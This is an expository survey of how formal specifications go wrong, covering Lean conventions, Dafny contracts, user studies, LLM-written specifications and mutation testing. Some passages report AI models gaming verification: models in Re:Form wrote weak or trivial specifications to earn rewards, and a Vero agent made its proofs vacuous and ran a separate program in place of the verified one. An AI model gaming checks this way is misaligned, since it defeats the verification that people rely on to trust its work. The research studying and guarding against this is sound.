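Wayne explains in *divide by zero* that the convention for division doesn't create a contradiction. The usual law that (*a*/*b*) × *b* = *a* already requires *b* to be nonzero, so a definition can give *a*/0 a value without violating it. Isabelle and Coq, two other proof assistants, do the same. With the convention, many laws need fewer conditions. In a 2023 Lean community discussion, Kevin Buzzard gave (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c* as the standard example, which holds even when *c* is zero because both sides are then zero. Without the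 convention, a user would have to prove at every division that the denominator is nonzero. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, considers alternatives, including a logic with a third truth value for undefined statements, and objects that such a logic would mean giving up classical logic.

Lean defines 1/0 as 0. When a newcomer asked in a 2025 Lean community thread whether such conventions were worth the risk of misreading formulas, Jireh Loreaux replied, "In short, yes", and added that they won't lead to invalid proofs. That is correct, but a valid proof may prove a statement the writer didn't intend. For example, "Some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but can be proved in Lean by taking *x* = 0.

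Junk values can also make a true statement false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a problem about two sets, *M* with the numbers *a*² + 1 and *N* with the numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The second expression equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, so *N* contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while *M* contains the same numbers without the 1. The correct answer is therefore that *M* is a proper subset of *N*. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so for *b* = 1, 2 or 3 the subtraction *b*² − 4*b* gives zero instead of a negative number, and the full expression gives 5. This removes 1 and 2 from *N* and makes it a proper subset of *M*, so no prover can prove the theorem as stated.

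Their checkers look for each division or subtraction that might go wrong and try to prove from the hypotheses that it can't. A warning means the attempt failed. Across 13 released versions of five benchmarks, the checkers produced 1,518 warnings about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Several versions are copies of one another and many warnings are harmless, so these counts aren't error rates.

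An unused hypothesis can be harmless when conventions happen to agree. The reflection formula for the gamma function, Γ(*z*)Γ(1 − *z*) = π/sin(π*z*), makes sense only when *z* is not an integer. In Lean it holds for every complex *z*, because both sides are 0 by convention at integers. Mei and Douglas still added the hypothesis that *z* is not an integer, to match the source. A vacuity check on hypotheses would flag it because the proof never uses it, but including it makes the formal statement more faithful.

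### Assumptions in program verifiers

A routine with a self-contradictory precondition passes a program verifier whatever its code does, as with the sorting contract that no list can meet. Dafny must prove the precondition wherever the routine is called, so the mistake usually shows up at the first call. This check can't catch the mistake in a library routine that nobody has called yet.

Contradictory axioms are more harmful. Programmers often declare an external routine without its code and have the verifier accept its contract as an axiom. If the contract specifies that the routine returns an integer greater than 3 and less than 4, the verifier will accept any code that follows a call to it, including code that divides by zero or returns the wrong list.

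The usual defense is a smoke test, in which the tool inserts the claim "false" at various points in the program and tries to prove it. The proof should fail at every point that execution can reach. If it succeeds, either the program can never reach that point or the assumptions there contradict each other. Boogie, a verifier on which Dafny was built, has an option that does this. Some unreachable code is deliberate, such as a branch that handles an error the programmer has proved impossible, so a person has to look at each case. A program can also pass the smoke test despite a contradiction, because automatic provers give up after a time limit and may not find it. Running the routine on one real input that meets its precondition takes little effort and shows directly that the precondition isn't contradictory.

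A contract can also be impossible to meet even when its precondition can be satisfied, as with the factoring specification when the number is prime. A smoke test on the precondition won't detect this, but a person or an AI agent may be able to prove that no program satisfies the contract.

### A gate that closes too late

Suppose an engineer specifies a railway crossing with the property G(approaching → F closed), meaning that whenever a train is approaching, the gate eventually closes. In the model, trains may or may not come, and the property holds even though the gate closes only after each train has passed. Replacing "closed" with "false" makes the property fail because trains do approach, and replacing "approaching" with "true" makes it fail because the gate never closes when no trains come, so neither part is vacuous. The property would also fail if the designer removed the gate's closing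 from the model, so it depends on the gate's movement as well.

The specification is still dangerously wrong, because it should have required the gate to be closed before the train reaches the road. None of these checks can detect the error, because they compare the formula with the model and neither contains that requirement. The interesting witness would show a train approaching and crossing the road before the gate closes. An engineer who read it would probably see the problem at once.

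## Experiments on people and language models reading and writing specifications

An engineer can catch the late crossing gate only by reading the formula or a trace. Researchers have started to measure how often readers notice such problems, and how often people and language models write specifications that have them.

### People reading temporal logic

Researchers who specify robot behavior in temporal logic often recommend it by claiming that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, collected 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but the authors. They then tested 62 adults from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw a grid on which robots were about to play capture the flag, and a specification for the blue team in signal temporal logic, which adds time windows and numerical limits to operators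 such as G and F. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Each judged 30 specifications, after instruction and some practice questions with feedback.

The participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected 50%. The participants also tended to answer "valid". They usually recognized a valid specification, but when a specification permitted a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all plans. Wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous mistake, because a solver may well return one of the losing plans.

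Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. Since the English version had no logical symbols, unfamiliar notation can't fully explain their errors. Longer and more deeply nested formulas didn't lead to significantly more errors either, though even the longest had only 49 symbols.

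Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. The 13 who knew the field well still varied widely in their scores, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The 45% figure is not an estimate of how often working engineers misjudge specifications. The game was new to all participants, a wrong answer usually cost them less than a dollar, and formal methods researchers seldom check specifications by hand. Engineers also know their own systems and can run a model checker. The tendency to answer "valid" is more likely to carry over to engineers, because Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalyzed data from an earlier study of people with training in logic.

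That study is *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which Greenman, Saarinen, Nelson and Krishnamurthi spent several years investigating how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, the logic of the request-and-grant property. Their participants were students in an advanced applied logic course and researchers who had used the logic before. In some tasks, participants translated between English and formulas, in both directions, and in others they judged whether a particular trace satisfied a formula. They did better on the trace questions than the capture-the-flag players, but their task was easier because they judged one trace instead of all possible plans and chose between two answers instead of three.

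Participants were good at turning formulas into English, but made many mistakes turning English into formulas. They dropped a G or an F, added one that didn't belong, or misunderstood "until". Dropping the G from the request property, for example, leaves "request → F grant", which constrains only the first moment, so a system that ignores every later request satisfies it. In linear temporal logic, "red until green" guarantees that green will eventually come, which the English phrase may leave open.

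Siu and colleagues also summarize older experiments on Z, a specification language based on set theory. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned about specifications as they would in everyday life, especially when a specification mentioned real things they knew about. Short courses taught people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. Students in a specification and verification class did better in a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), answering correctly 89% of the time about symbols and 79% about logical implications. Their accuracy fell to 63% on operations that the specification left incomplete.

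Together these studies suggest that people with some training can put a formula into words fairly well but have trouble working out what it permits. This is a good reason to show engineers traces such as interesting witnesses, since judging one trace seems easier than imagining all of them. Siu and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, showing example executions and having people choose the valid specification from several instead of approving a single one.

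### Language models writing contracts for programs

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The agents wrote these for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They could run the verifier and test their drafts on three sample cases, all of which a correct specification should accept.

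To score the results, Agarwal and colleagues compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete cases. The hidden tests included valid and invalid inputs, and right and wrong outputs. Most of the cases that a specification should reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. A successful hack makes a plausible program produce a wrong output, the kind of error that a specification needs to rule out.

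Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three open-weight models scored between 21% and 26%, in large part because their specifications often didn't compile. Stronger models have come out since. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong.

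One problem is to pair up all the whole numbers from *l* to *r* so that the two numbers in each pair have a greatest common divisor of 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition requiring that the numbers in a pair be in range, different and not both even. This doesn't rule out shared factors other than 2, so for the numbers 3 to 6 the specification accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. Two hacks exposed the mistake.

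Another problem is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of *P*²/*S*, where *P* is the perimeter and *S* the area. The same model's specification required a rectangle but not the smallest value. Gemini made the opposite error on a geometry problem, writing an elaborate postcondition that rejected correct answers, while Claude found a simpler one that worked.

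GPT-5.3-Codex scored 58%, but it would have scored 77% if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept. So nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted every case they should but also at least one they shouldn't.

The results also indicate that specifications were harder to get right than code for GPT-5.3-Codex on problems where every input has just one right output, which makes programs easy to test. The model got the specification wrong on 197 of the 489 such problems. Agarwal and colleagues had Python programs by the same model for 187 of those 197, and 153 of the programs were correct. To fail as often at code as at specifications, the model would have had to write wrong programs for more than half of the 292 problems whose specifications it got right, which seems very unlikely.

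The comparison is a little unfair to specifications, because a specification also has to reject invalid inputs, while a program can do anything with them. Contest problems also have short solutions, whereas an operating system kernel may be much longer than its specification, so the result could be different for kernels.

The same model made three separate attempts at every problem. At least one attempt passed on 75.6% of the problems, but all three passed on only 34.8%. On about 41% of the problems, then, some attempts passed and others failed, and a close enough comparison would have found a disagreement. This supports writing a specification more than once, even when the same model writes every version.

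*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models supply the many hints that VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory, needs to complete a proof. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each received 303 C functions in three versions. One version described the intended behavior in English, and the other two already had formal contracts. Of the 2,727 outputs, 31.4% verified. In a sample of failures, most errors concerned syntax or missing hints about memory, not general logic.

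Researchers then compared the contracts in the outputs with the intended behavior. They judged 87% equivalent, 5% stronger, 4% weaker and 3% different in some other way. The 87% overstates the model's ability, because in two-thirds of the cases the model already had a formal contract and only needed to leave it unchanged. When the model had only English to work from, 71% of the contracts were equivalent and 13% were weaker. These English-only cases account for 114 of the 116 weakened contracts in the study.

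Even these figures are uncertain. Before the researchers resolved their disagreements, their judgments of the contracts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed on more than 275 of the 909 contracts that models had written from English, which Fan and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in the descriptions. If two careful readers can't agree on what a description requires, it may have no single correct contract.

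Rewarding models for specifications that pass verification can teach them to write weak ones. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs, at first rewarding them whenever Dafny could verify the result. For the largest model (14 billion parameters), this raised the share of verified outputs from 63% to 93%, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference version rose only from 34% to 37%. The models had learned to leave out conditions that were hard to prove and to add useless ones such as "abc" = "abc". For example, one program searched an *n* × *n* grid for a princess, marked "p". The reference specification required the returned cell to contain "p", while the model's required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than *n*.

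Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications that were at least as strong as the reference. To earn it, a specification had to accept every input that the reference accepted, and its postcondition had to imply the reference's postcondition on those inputs. With this reward, 86% of the largest model's outputs verified and 55% were at least as strong as the reference.

Weak specifications remained common even with the extra reward. Among 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it, Yan and colleagues counted 60 weak specifications, 51 that Dafny couldn't verify and 4 trivial ones. Some of the 60 may not have been weak, because the category includes cases where the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons. The references came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

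A contract derived from code may also describe what the program does instead of what it should do, which can preserve the code's bugs. The trained model sometimes avoided this. When Yan and colleagues gave it a faulty absolute-value routine, it wrote a postcondition that the result must not be negative, and Dafny rejected the code. The model could have inferred the intended meaning from the routine's name, "Abs".

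### Language models translating mathematics

Mohammad and Sheikh give three well-formed Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded.

1. If *K* is compact and nonempty and *f* is continuous on *K*, then some *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K*.
2. The same statement without "nonempty".
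3. The first statement with the quantifiers swapped, so that for every *y* in *K* there is some *x* in *K* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

The first version is the intended theorem. The second is false because the empty set is compact and has no point where a function could attain a value. The third is true but trivial, since *x* can equal *y*. A failed proof attempt might expose the error in the second version, but not in the third, which has a one-line proof.

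The false version is also the most literal one, because the English sentence doesn't include the word "nonempty" either. Mathematicians add that condition without thinking about it, so a faithful translation sometimes has to depart from the source's wording.

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one system's translations in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from their sources. Their workshop paper doesn't identify the system and gives few details, so the figure is only a rough indication.

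*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of mathematics, with about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and a model judge considered it faithful. The best scores were 9.8% on statements, 16.7% on definitions, and 2.6% on about 700 entries that depend on the deepest chains of earlier definitions. The systems tested were fairly small or had open weights, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

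Most of the translations failed to compile, which does no harm because nobody will mistake a statement that Lean rejects for a theorem. The translations that compiled are the bigger worry. Even for the system with the best overall score on statements, the judge found only 48% of those that compiled faithful. Kimina had the highest compile rate, 27%, but the judge found just 8% of its compiled statements faithful, so choosing a system by compile rate would have favored one of the worst.

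The 2.6% figure fits the earlier suspicion that wrong statements are most common where definitions are deepest, but it isn't strong evidence because it combines unfaithful statements with statements that didn't compile.

### How each measure of faithfulness goes wrong

All these rates depend on the method used to decide whether two statements mean the same thing. Mohammad and Sheikh compared several automatic methods. They started with correct Lean statements and altered some of them by fixed rules, such as swapping two quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis. They then measured how many altered statements each method detected while wrongly flagging about 3% of the faithful ones (2% for type-checking).

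| Method | Altered statements detected | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type-checking | 11% | Any well-formed statement with the wrong meaning |
| Attempting a proof | 41% | True statements that differ from the source |
| Back-translation | 59% | Changes that English blurs or the translator corrects |
| Model judge | 63% | Small changes to familiar-looking statements |
| Testing consequences | 90% | Changes that affect none of the chosen consequences |

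(The paper's abstract gives the 41% as the figure for type-checking, but its results table assigns it to proof attempts.)

In back-translation, a model turns the formal statement back into English, and a person or program compares the result with the original. A model that recognizes the extreme value theorem may write out the familiar version even if the formal statement has its quantifiers in the wrong order, which hides the error. Attempting a proof can also wrongly flag a faithful statement that is merely hard to prove.

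Model judges also miss errors in program specifications. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. Those 49 made up about 14% of the specifications it approved. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed, though a few of these rejections may have been right, since the tests can miss errors.

Judges that do well on easier mathematics can do much worse on advanced material. Patel and colleagues tested judges on translations that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. One judge was right about 84% of the time on an existing benchmark but only 56% of the time on their graduate-level statements, where guessing would be right roughly half the time. The larger judge they used for their main results fell from 86% to 75%, so the faithfulness figures for *MathAtlas* could be much too high or much too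 low.

The method with the best score in the table tests consequences. A language model reads the informal statement and proposes other statements that should follow from it or imply it, along with some that should not. Lean then tests whether the formal version has the same logical relations to them. Its 90% score probably overstates how well the method works in practice, because Mohammad and Sheikh designed many of the consequences to expose the same kinds of change they had introduced. On 384 model-generated translations, the method agreed with expert judgments with a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for a model judge and 0.81 between two experts.

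One of the method's misses is more serious than the paper suggests. The method accepted a formal version of "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" that replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The monoid version is false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that no consequence could reveal. For example, the map from pairs of natural numbers to their sums has a trivial kernel, since only (0, 0) maps to 0, but it isn't injective, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both map to 1.

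Mohammad and Sheikh define a formal statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. This definition counts the trivial version of the extreme value theorem as faithful, because any two theorems are provably equivalent. If Lean can prove both the extreme value theorem and its trivial version, it can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly.

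Testing consequences works in practice partly because each proof attempt is limited to basic tactics and 30 seconds, so Lean may fail to prove a deep consequence from a trivial statement. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove many of the method's false alarms. But a strong enough prover could prove every true consequence without using the candidate statement, and the test would then show only whether the candidate was true.

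Program contracts don't have this problem, because they describe a relation between inputs and outputs. Two contracts are equivalent if they accept the same cases, and the pair 3 and 6 satisfies "not both even" but not "greatest common divisor 1". For theorems, comparing the conclusions without the hypotheses partly solves the problem. For example, on the open interval from 0 to 1, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* has no maximum, so it violates the conclusion of the extreme value theorem but satisfies the conclusion of the trivial version. But this comparison would also reject harmless rewordings that are equivalent only when the hypotheses hold.

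## Testing specifications by trying to satisfy them with wrong programs

Mutation testing of specifications looks for faults in the specification, rather than in the program as ordinary testing does. The engineer starts with a program that verifies and changes the program but not the specification, usually in one small way such as replacing ">" with "<" or deleting a line. The changed program is called a mutant. A mutant is killed if the verifier rejects it and survives if it still verifies. If a survivor is wrong, the specification accepts at least one wrong program, which a solver might return.

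### A maximum that is too large

This Dafny routine finds the largest number in an array.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> m >= a[i]
{
  m := a[0];
  for i := 1 to a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> m >= a[j]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  }
}
```

The contract requires a nonempty array ("requires") and a result at least as large as every element ("ensures"). The "invariant" line helps Dafny with the proof by stating a condition that holds on every pass through the loop. The routine is correct and returns 7 for the array 3, 7, 5. The table shows three mutants, first under this contract and then with one more clause added.

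| Change | Result for 3, 7, 5 | Original contract | With the extra clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | 3 | Rejected | Rejected |
| `m := a[i]` becomes `m := a[i] + 1` | 8 | Verifies | Rejected |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | 7 | Verifies | Verifies |

The second mutant shows that the specification is missing a clause requiring the result to be one of the elements. When adding it, the programmer also has to add a matching invariant, or Dafny can't verify even the correct routine.

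The third mutant survives any correct contract because it behaves exactly like the original. When `a[i]` equals `m`, copying one into the other changes nothing. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and they can't learn anything about the specification from it.

A killed mutant can also be misleading. Suppose the programmer had written the invariant that `m` is one of the elements seen so far but forgotten to put the corresponding clause in the contract. Dafny would reject the second mutant for breaking the invariant, although the contract would still allow 8. A solver that wrote its own loop could leave out the invariant.

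### Reading the survivors

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated this method for Dafny in *MutDafny*, using 40 kinds of change. They adapted 30 from tools for other languages and derived 10 from bug fixes in Dafny projects. The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specifications killed 82% of its mutants, but 30,459 mutants survived in total, far too many to read.

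One person therefore spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 50 were unclear and 77 pointed to weaknesses in just five specifications. One of the five, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a routine that returned the tree unchanged would pass verification. A language model had written the other four, and earlier researchers had already found that three of those were weak.

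Five weak specifications in 24 files is a high rate, though some of the programs are beginners' exercises. The kill rate was a poor guide to these faults, because one wrong program that satisfies a specification is enough to show that it is weak.

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mutates the specification instead, making it stricter and checking whether the unchanged program still verifies. If it does, the program does more than the original specification requires, and an engineer can decide whether to add the extra requirement. Amaral and colleagues credit this technique with finding two faults in 14 Dafny methods. IronSpec also includes automatic sanity checks and a methodology for writing tests of specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that IronSpec found ten specification bugs in all, across six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug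 allowed an incorrect program to verify.

### Certificates of weakness and strength

Silva and colleagues avoid most of the reading by asking whether the specification allows more than one output for the same input, a narrower question that a machine can sometimes answer. They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some permitted input, and strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input.

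To show that a specification is too weak, the tool looks for a mutant, an altered version of the program, that still verifies but returns a different output from the original on some input. Requiring such an input rules out mutants that always return the same output as the original. One routine computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the routine's body with "return 0", and the program still verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0. Anyone can check the result by running Dafny on the two programs, without trusting the tool.

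To certify a contract's strength, the tool writes a second routine that calls the first one twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about each call from the contract alone, so the two results could be any outputs the contract allows. If Dafny proves them equal, the contract allows at most one output, and the verified original shows that it allows at least one. For example, when a routine should return the absolute value of −7, the contract "the result is not negative" allows one call to return 0 and the other 7, so the proof fails. If the contract also requires the result to be the input or its negation, both calls must return 7.

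A specification may still be strong if Dafny fails to prove that it is, because Dafny sometimes needs hints to complete a proof. For example, it may fail to prove without a hint that two lists are equal, even when it has already established that they agree at every position.

The tool automatically certified 91.3% of 3,910 methods from two collections. The researchers completed four more by hand, and a Claude agent did the remaining 336 for about $90. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. These counts don't show how often weak specifications occur naturally, because a language model was asked to write a deliberately weak one for every problem in the larger collection.

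The comparison with existing labels is more informative. Among the larger collection's single-method files, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled strong were weak. In the smaller collection, where people had assigned the labels, 19 of the 185 specifications labeled strong were weak, about 10%. Some of the 19 may leave open only details that nobody cares about. The tool found several weaknesses in that collection only by swapping the order of elements in an output, and the order may not matter to someone who wants the elements that two lists share.

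The crudest mutation, which replaces a program's whole body with default values such as 0 or an empty list, was also the most productive. It alone exposed 69% of the 431 weak specifications in a sample, using under 1% of all the mutants. A solver looking for the easiest answer would find most of these loopholes immediately.

A strong specification can still be wrong. One contract in the human-labeled collection allows exactly one output for each input, but not the one that the task description asks for. A weak specification isn't always wrong, either. The task of pairing up numbers that share no common factor often has several right answers, and a correct specification has to allow them all. A certificate of weakness therefore exposes a fault only if someone knows that the task has a single right answer, since at least one of the two outputs must then be wrong.

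### Deciding which survivors are wrong

Information about intent can come from a person, a trusted program or a set of tests. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses tests. Its method doesn't require a program, because it takes a test with a known correct output, alters that output and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version.

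*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses all three sources. AI agents wrote formal specifications for 500 issues in open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and a set of tests. A specification had to accept a formal version of the fix and reject both the original faulty code and at least 80% of mutants. In this and a second collection of issues, the verifier rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants. The threshold is below 100% because some mutants change only values that the specification leaves free on purpose. A specification that rejected those too would accept only one way of writing the answer.

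Other agents, which had not seen the fix, then tried to write wrong programs that the verifier would accept. In one issue, the web framework Django deleted a record from the database but failed to clear the identifier from the copy in memory. The agents wrote 20 programs against one specification of the fix. One program cleared the identifier only if it wasn't zero, another deleted the record twice, and a third did the job correctly and then looped forever. The verifier rejected 18 of the 20, and a translation tool couldn't process another.

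The remaining program passed verification. It cleared the identifier before asking the database to delete the record, and restored it if the database refused. Ma and colleagues turned this program into a real patch, which passed all the issue's tests. They concluded that the specification had accepted a correct program written in an unusual way.

Tests can give the wrong verdict on a survivor, though. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which a patch went wrong and the developers' fix did not, and only 58.2% of the issues had patches that passed both checks. In the Django case the verdict doesn't depend on the tests alone, because the two orders of events differ visibly only when the deletion fails, and in that case the program restores the identifier.

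### Repairing a specification one clause at a time

An earlier version of the Django specification accepted two wrong programs. Both took the number of deleted records from the database's statistics instead of the reply to the delete command. In the real system, reading those statistics takes a second query, and one of Django's tests allows only a single query.

A specification can be repaired by adding a clause to forbid each trick or by stating a requirement that rules out the whole family. In the maximum example, someone who sees the result 8 could add a clause that the result must not be exactly one more than an element. This rejects the mutant, but a routine that adds 2 can still verify. Each added clause may also need new invariants and might reject a correct program. Ma and colleagues instead rewrote the specification so that the program had no permission to read any of the database's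 own fields, which ruled out the whole family of tricks, including variants that no agent had tried. In the smaller example, requiring the maximum to be one of the elements has the same effect.

Mutating the functions that a specification covers can't reveal that the specification omits part of the task. When agents had to write specifications from the issue and the code alone, 56% of the specifications passed an audit by other AI agents. About 4% allowed faulty versions of the functions they covered to pass verification, but 42.5% omitted some of the behavior that the issue required.

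These omissions may explain why writing specifications didn't help the agents fix bugs. Agents told to write a specification and verify their code against it resolved between 84% and 86% of the issues, compared with 85.0% for agents that did neither. Agents given a finished specification resolved between 94% and 96%. The writers of the finished specifications had seen the developers' fix and could include information missing from the issue, so the gain didn't come only from the specifications being formal. Knowing which functions to change explains part of the gain, but the specification added about 7 percentage points beyond that.

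### Specifications that no program can meet

A wrong program that passes verification shows that its specification is too weak. If a specification is too strong or false, every program fails, and people may blame the solver. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write and verify programs for 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications. Instead of submitting a solution, an agent could challenge the specifications by proving that the supplied reference program violated one, that no program could meet one, or that several contradicted one another.

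Trying to satisfy specifications with wrong programs exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine projects. Mistranslation in a single project caused 16 of them. In another project, two specifications that people had reviewed contradicted each other about the character "=", which marks padding in a common text encoding. One required the routine to accept it as padding, and the other required the routine to reject it.

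Three more faults were in the specifications for a key-value store. These specifications covered every type of key and every function for comparing keys, including nonsensical ones. An agent chose a comparison function that gives the same answer for every pair. If that answer is "less", the list 5, 5 counts as strictly increasing, so the claim that strictly increasing lists have no duplicates is false. Ye and colleagues repaired the specifications by requiring the comparison function to obey basic laws.

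Seven faulty specifications concerned bitmasks, which are rows of ones and zeros. Three required the combination of two bitmasks to be as long as the first, but the reference program stops at the end of the shorter one. The other four compared counts of ones held in 64-bit machine words, and failed for bitmasks long enough to make a count overflow. Such a bitmask would take up more than two million terabytes, so the fault would never matter in practice, but it made the specifications impossible to prove. A second AI auditor found that the first repair for these four was also wrong. Ye and colleagues then added a condition that the counts fit in a machine word, and proved that the reference program met all seven repaired specifications.

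The agents' own solutions sometimes exposed weak specifications, which proofs of impossibility don't do. One project was to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program used an efficient method that took 409 lines and was hard to reason about. Three of the four agent setups replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it met all 19 specifications. The replacement gives correct answers but would be far too slow for real use, which the specifications allowed because none of them limited running time.

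Another agent, whose task was to find the lowest-weight paths through a network, used a trick that no extra clause in the specification could have stopped. In its proofs, it defined the function as whatever answer the specification accepts, which made the proofs trivial. It then used a Lean feature to run a separate, ordinary program in place of that function. The program agreed with the reference on 20,440 test networks, but the proofs didn't apply to it. Ye and colleagues responded by banning the feature from submitted programs.

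## Fault records from projects with and without formal specifications

Plain-English specifications can also be wrong. To judge whether formal ones remove errors, it is necessary to know how often projects that use plain English fail because of errors in the specification rather than the implementation.

### Specification errors in ordinary projects

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning their effects were potentially significant or catastrophic. They most commonly arose because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because people misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system. NASA (2013)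 describes a later review with similar results, which traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors.

The errors Lutz studied all surfaced late. By system testing, programmers have already fixed many coding mistakes, because code reviews and unit tests compare the code with what the programmer thinks it should do. A mistaken requirement passes those checks, so requirements errors make up a larger share of late errors than of all errors. Software is also usually the only part of a spacecraft that engineers can still change at that stage, according to NASA's review, so some software changes are made to fix hardware problems.

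*Out of control* (2003), from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classifies failures of industrial control systems by the phase in which each incident's primary cause arose. The analysis dates from a 1995 edition. The counts here are derived from the percentages for 34 incidents in FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*.

| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
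|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 34 incidents were not a random sample, because HSE wanted to raise awareness and used cases in which obvious defects could have been prevented. Even a random sample of that size would leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way on the 44%. Assigning each incident a single primary cause also hides combinations, such as a vague specification that a careless designer then misread.

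IT managers also attributed half of all project failures to requirements problems in a 1995 Standish Group survey, according to Hall's *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*. The survey recorded opinions, and managers whose projects failed may prefer to blame the requirements rather than the management.

So specification errors are common among the errors that survive to late testing or cause accidents, though none of these figures measures the chance that a given specification is wrong. Precise wording does not automatically prevent such errors. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, in *What Went Wrong?*, describes an alarm designed to sound when the pressure in a firefighting water supply fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent. The requirement "Sound the alarm whenever the pressure is below the limit"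 is easy to formalize, and the alarm would have met it.

### Questions that arise while writing

The best argument for formal specifications is that writing one can expose cases that an English requirement leaves open without anyone noticing, even if nothing is ever proved. Someone who has to define "the water supply is available" in terms of valves and pressures may well ask what happens when a valve is closed. Mathematicians similarly report finding gaps in published proofs when they formalize them.

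British Aerospace compared development with and without formal specifications on a trusted gateway, a small device that reads messages and sends each one to a high-security, low-security or error output. Finney (1998) reviews the trial in a thesis on measuring the effects of formal methods. Two teams started from the same customer requirements and did not discuss the project with each other. One team used the company's normal process, and the other added specifications in VDM, a formal language, where they seemed useful, but did no formal proofs. At the first stage each team had one engineer, and a monitoring group that acted as the customer logged the engineers' questions. Finney calculated approximate numbers from the published percentages.

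| Subject of the question | Engineer using VDM | Other engineer |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | 25 | 24 |
| Data | 19 | 4 |
| Exceptional conditions | 8 | 3 |
| Design constraints | 8 | 9 |

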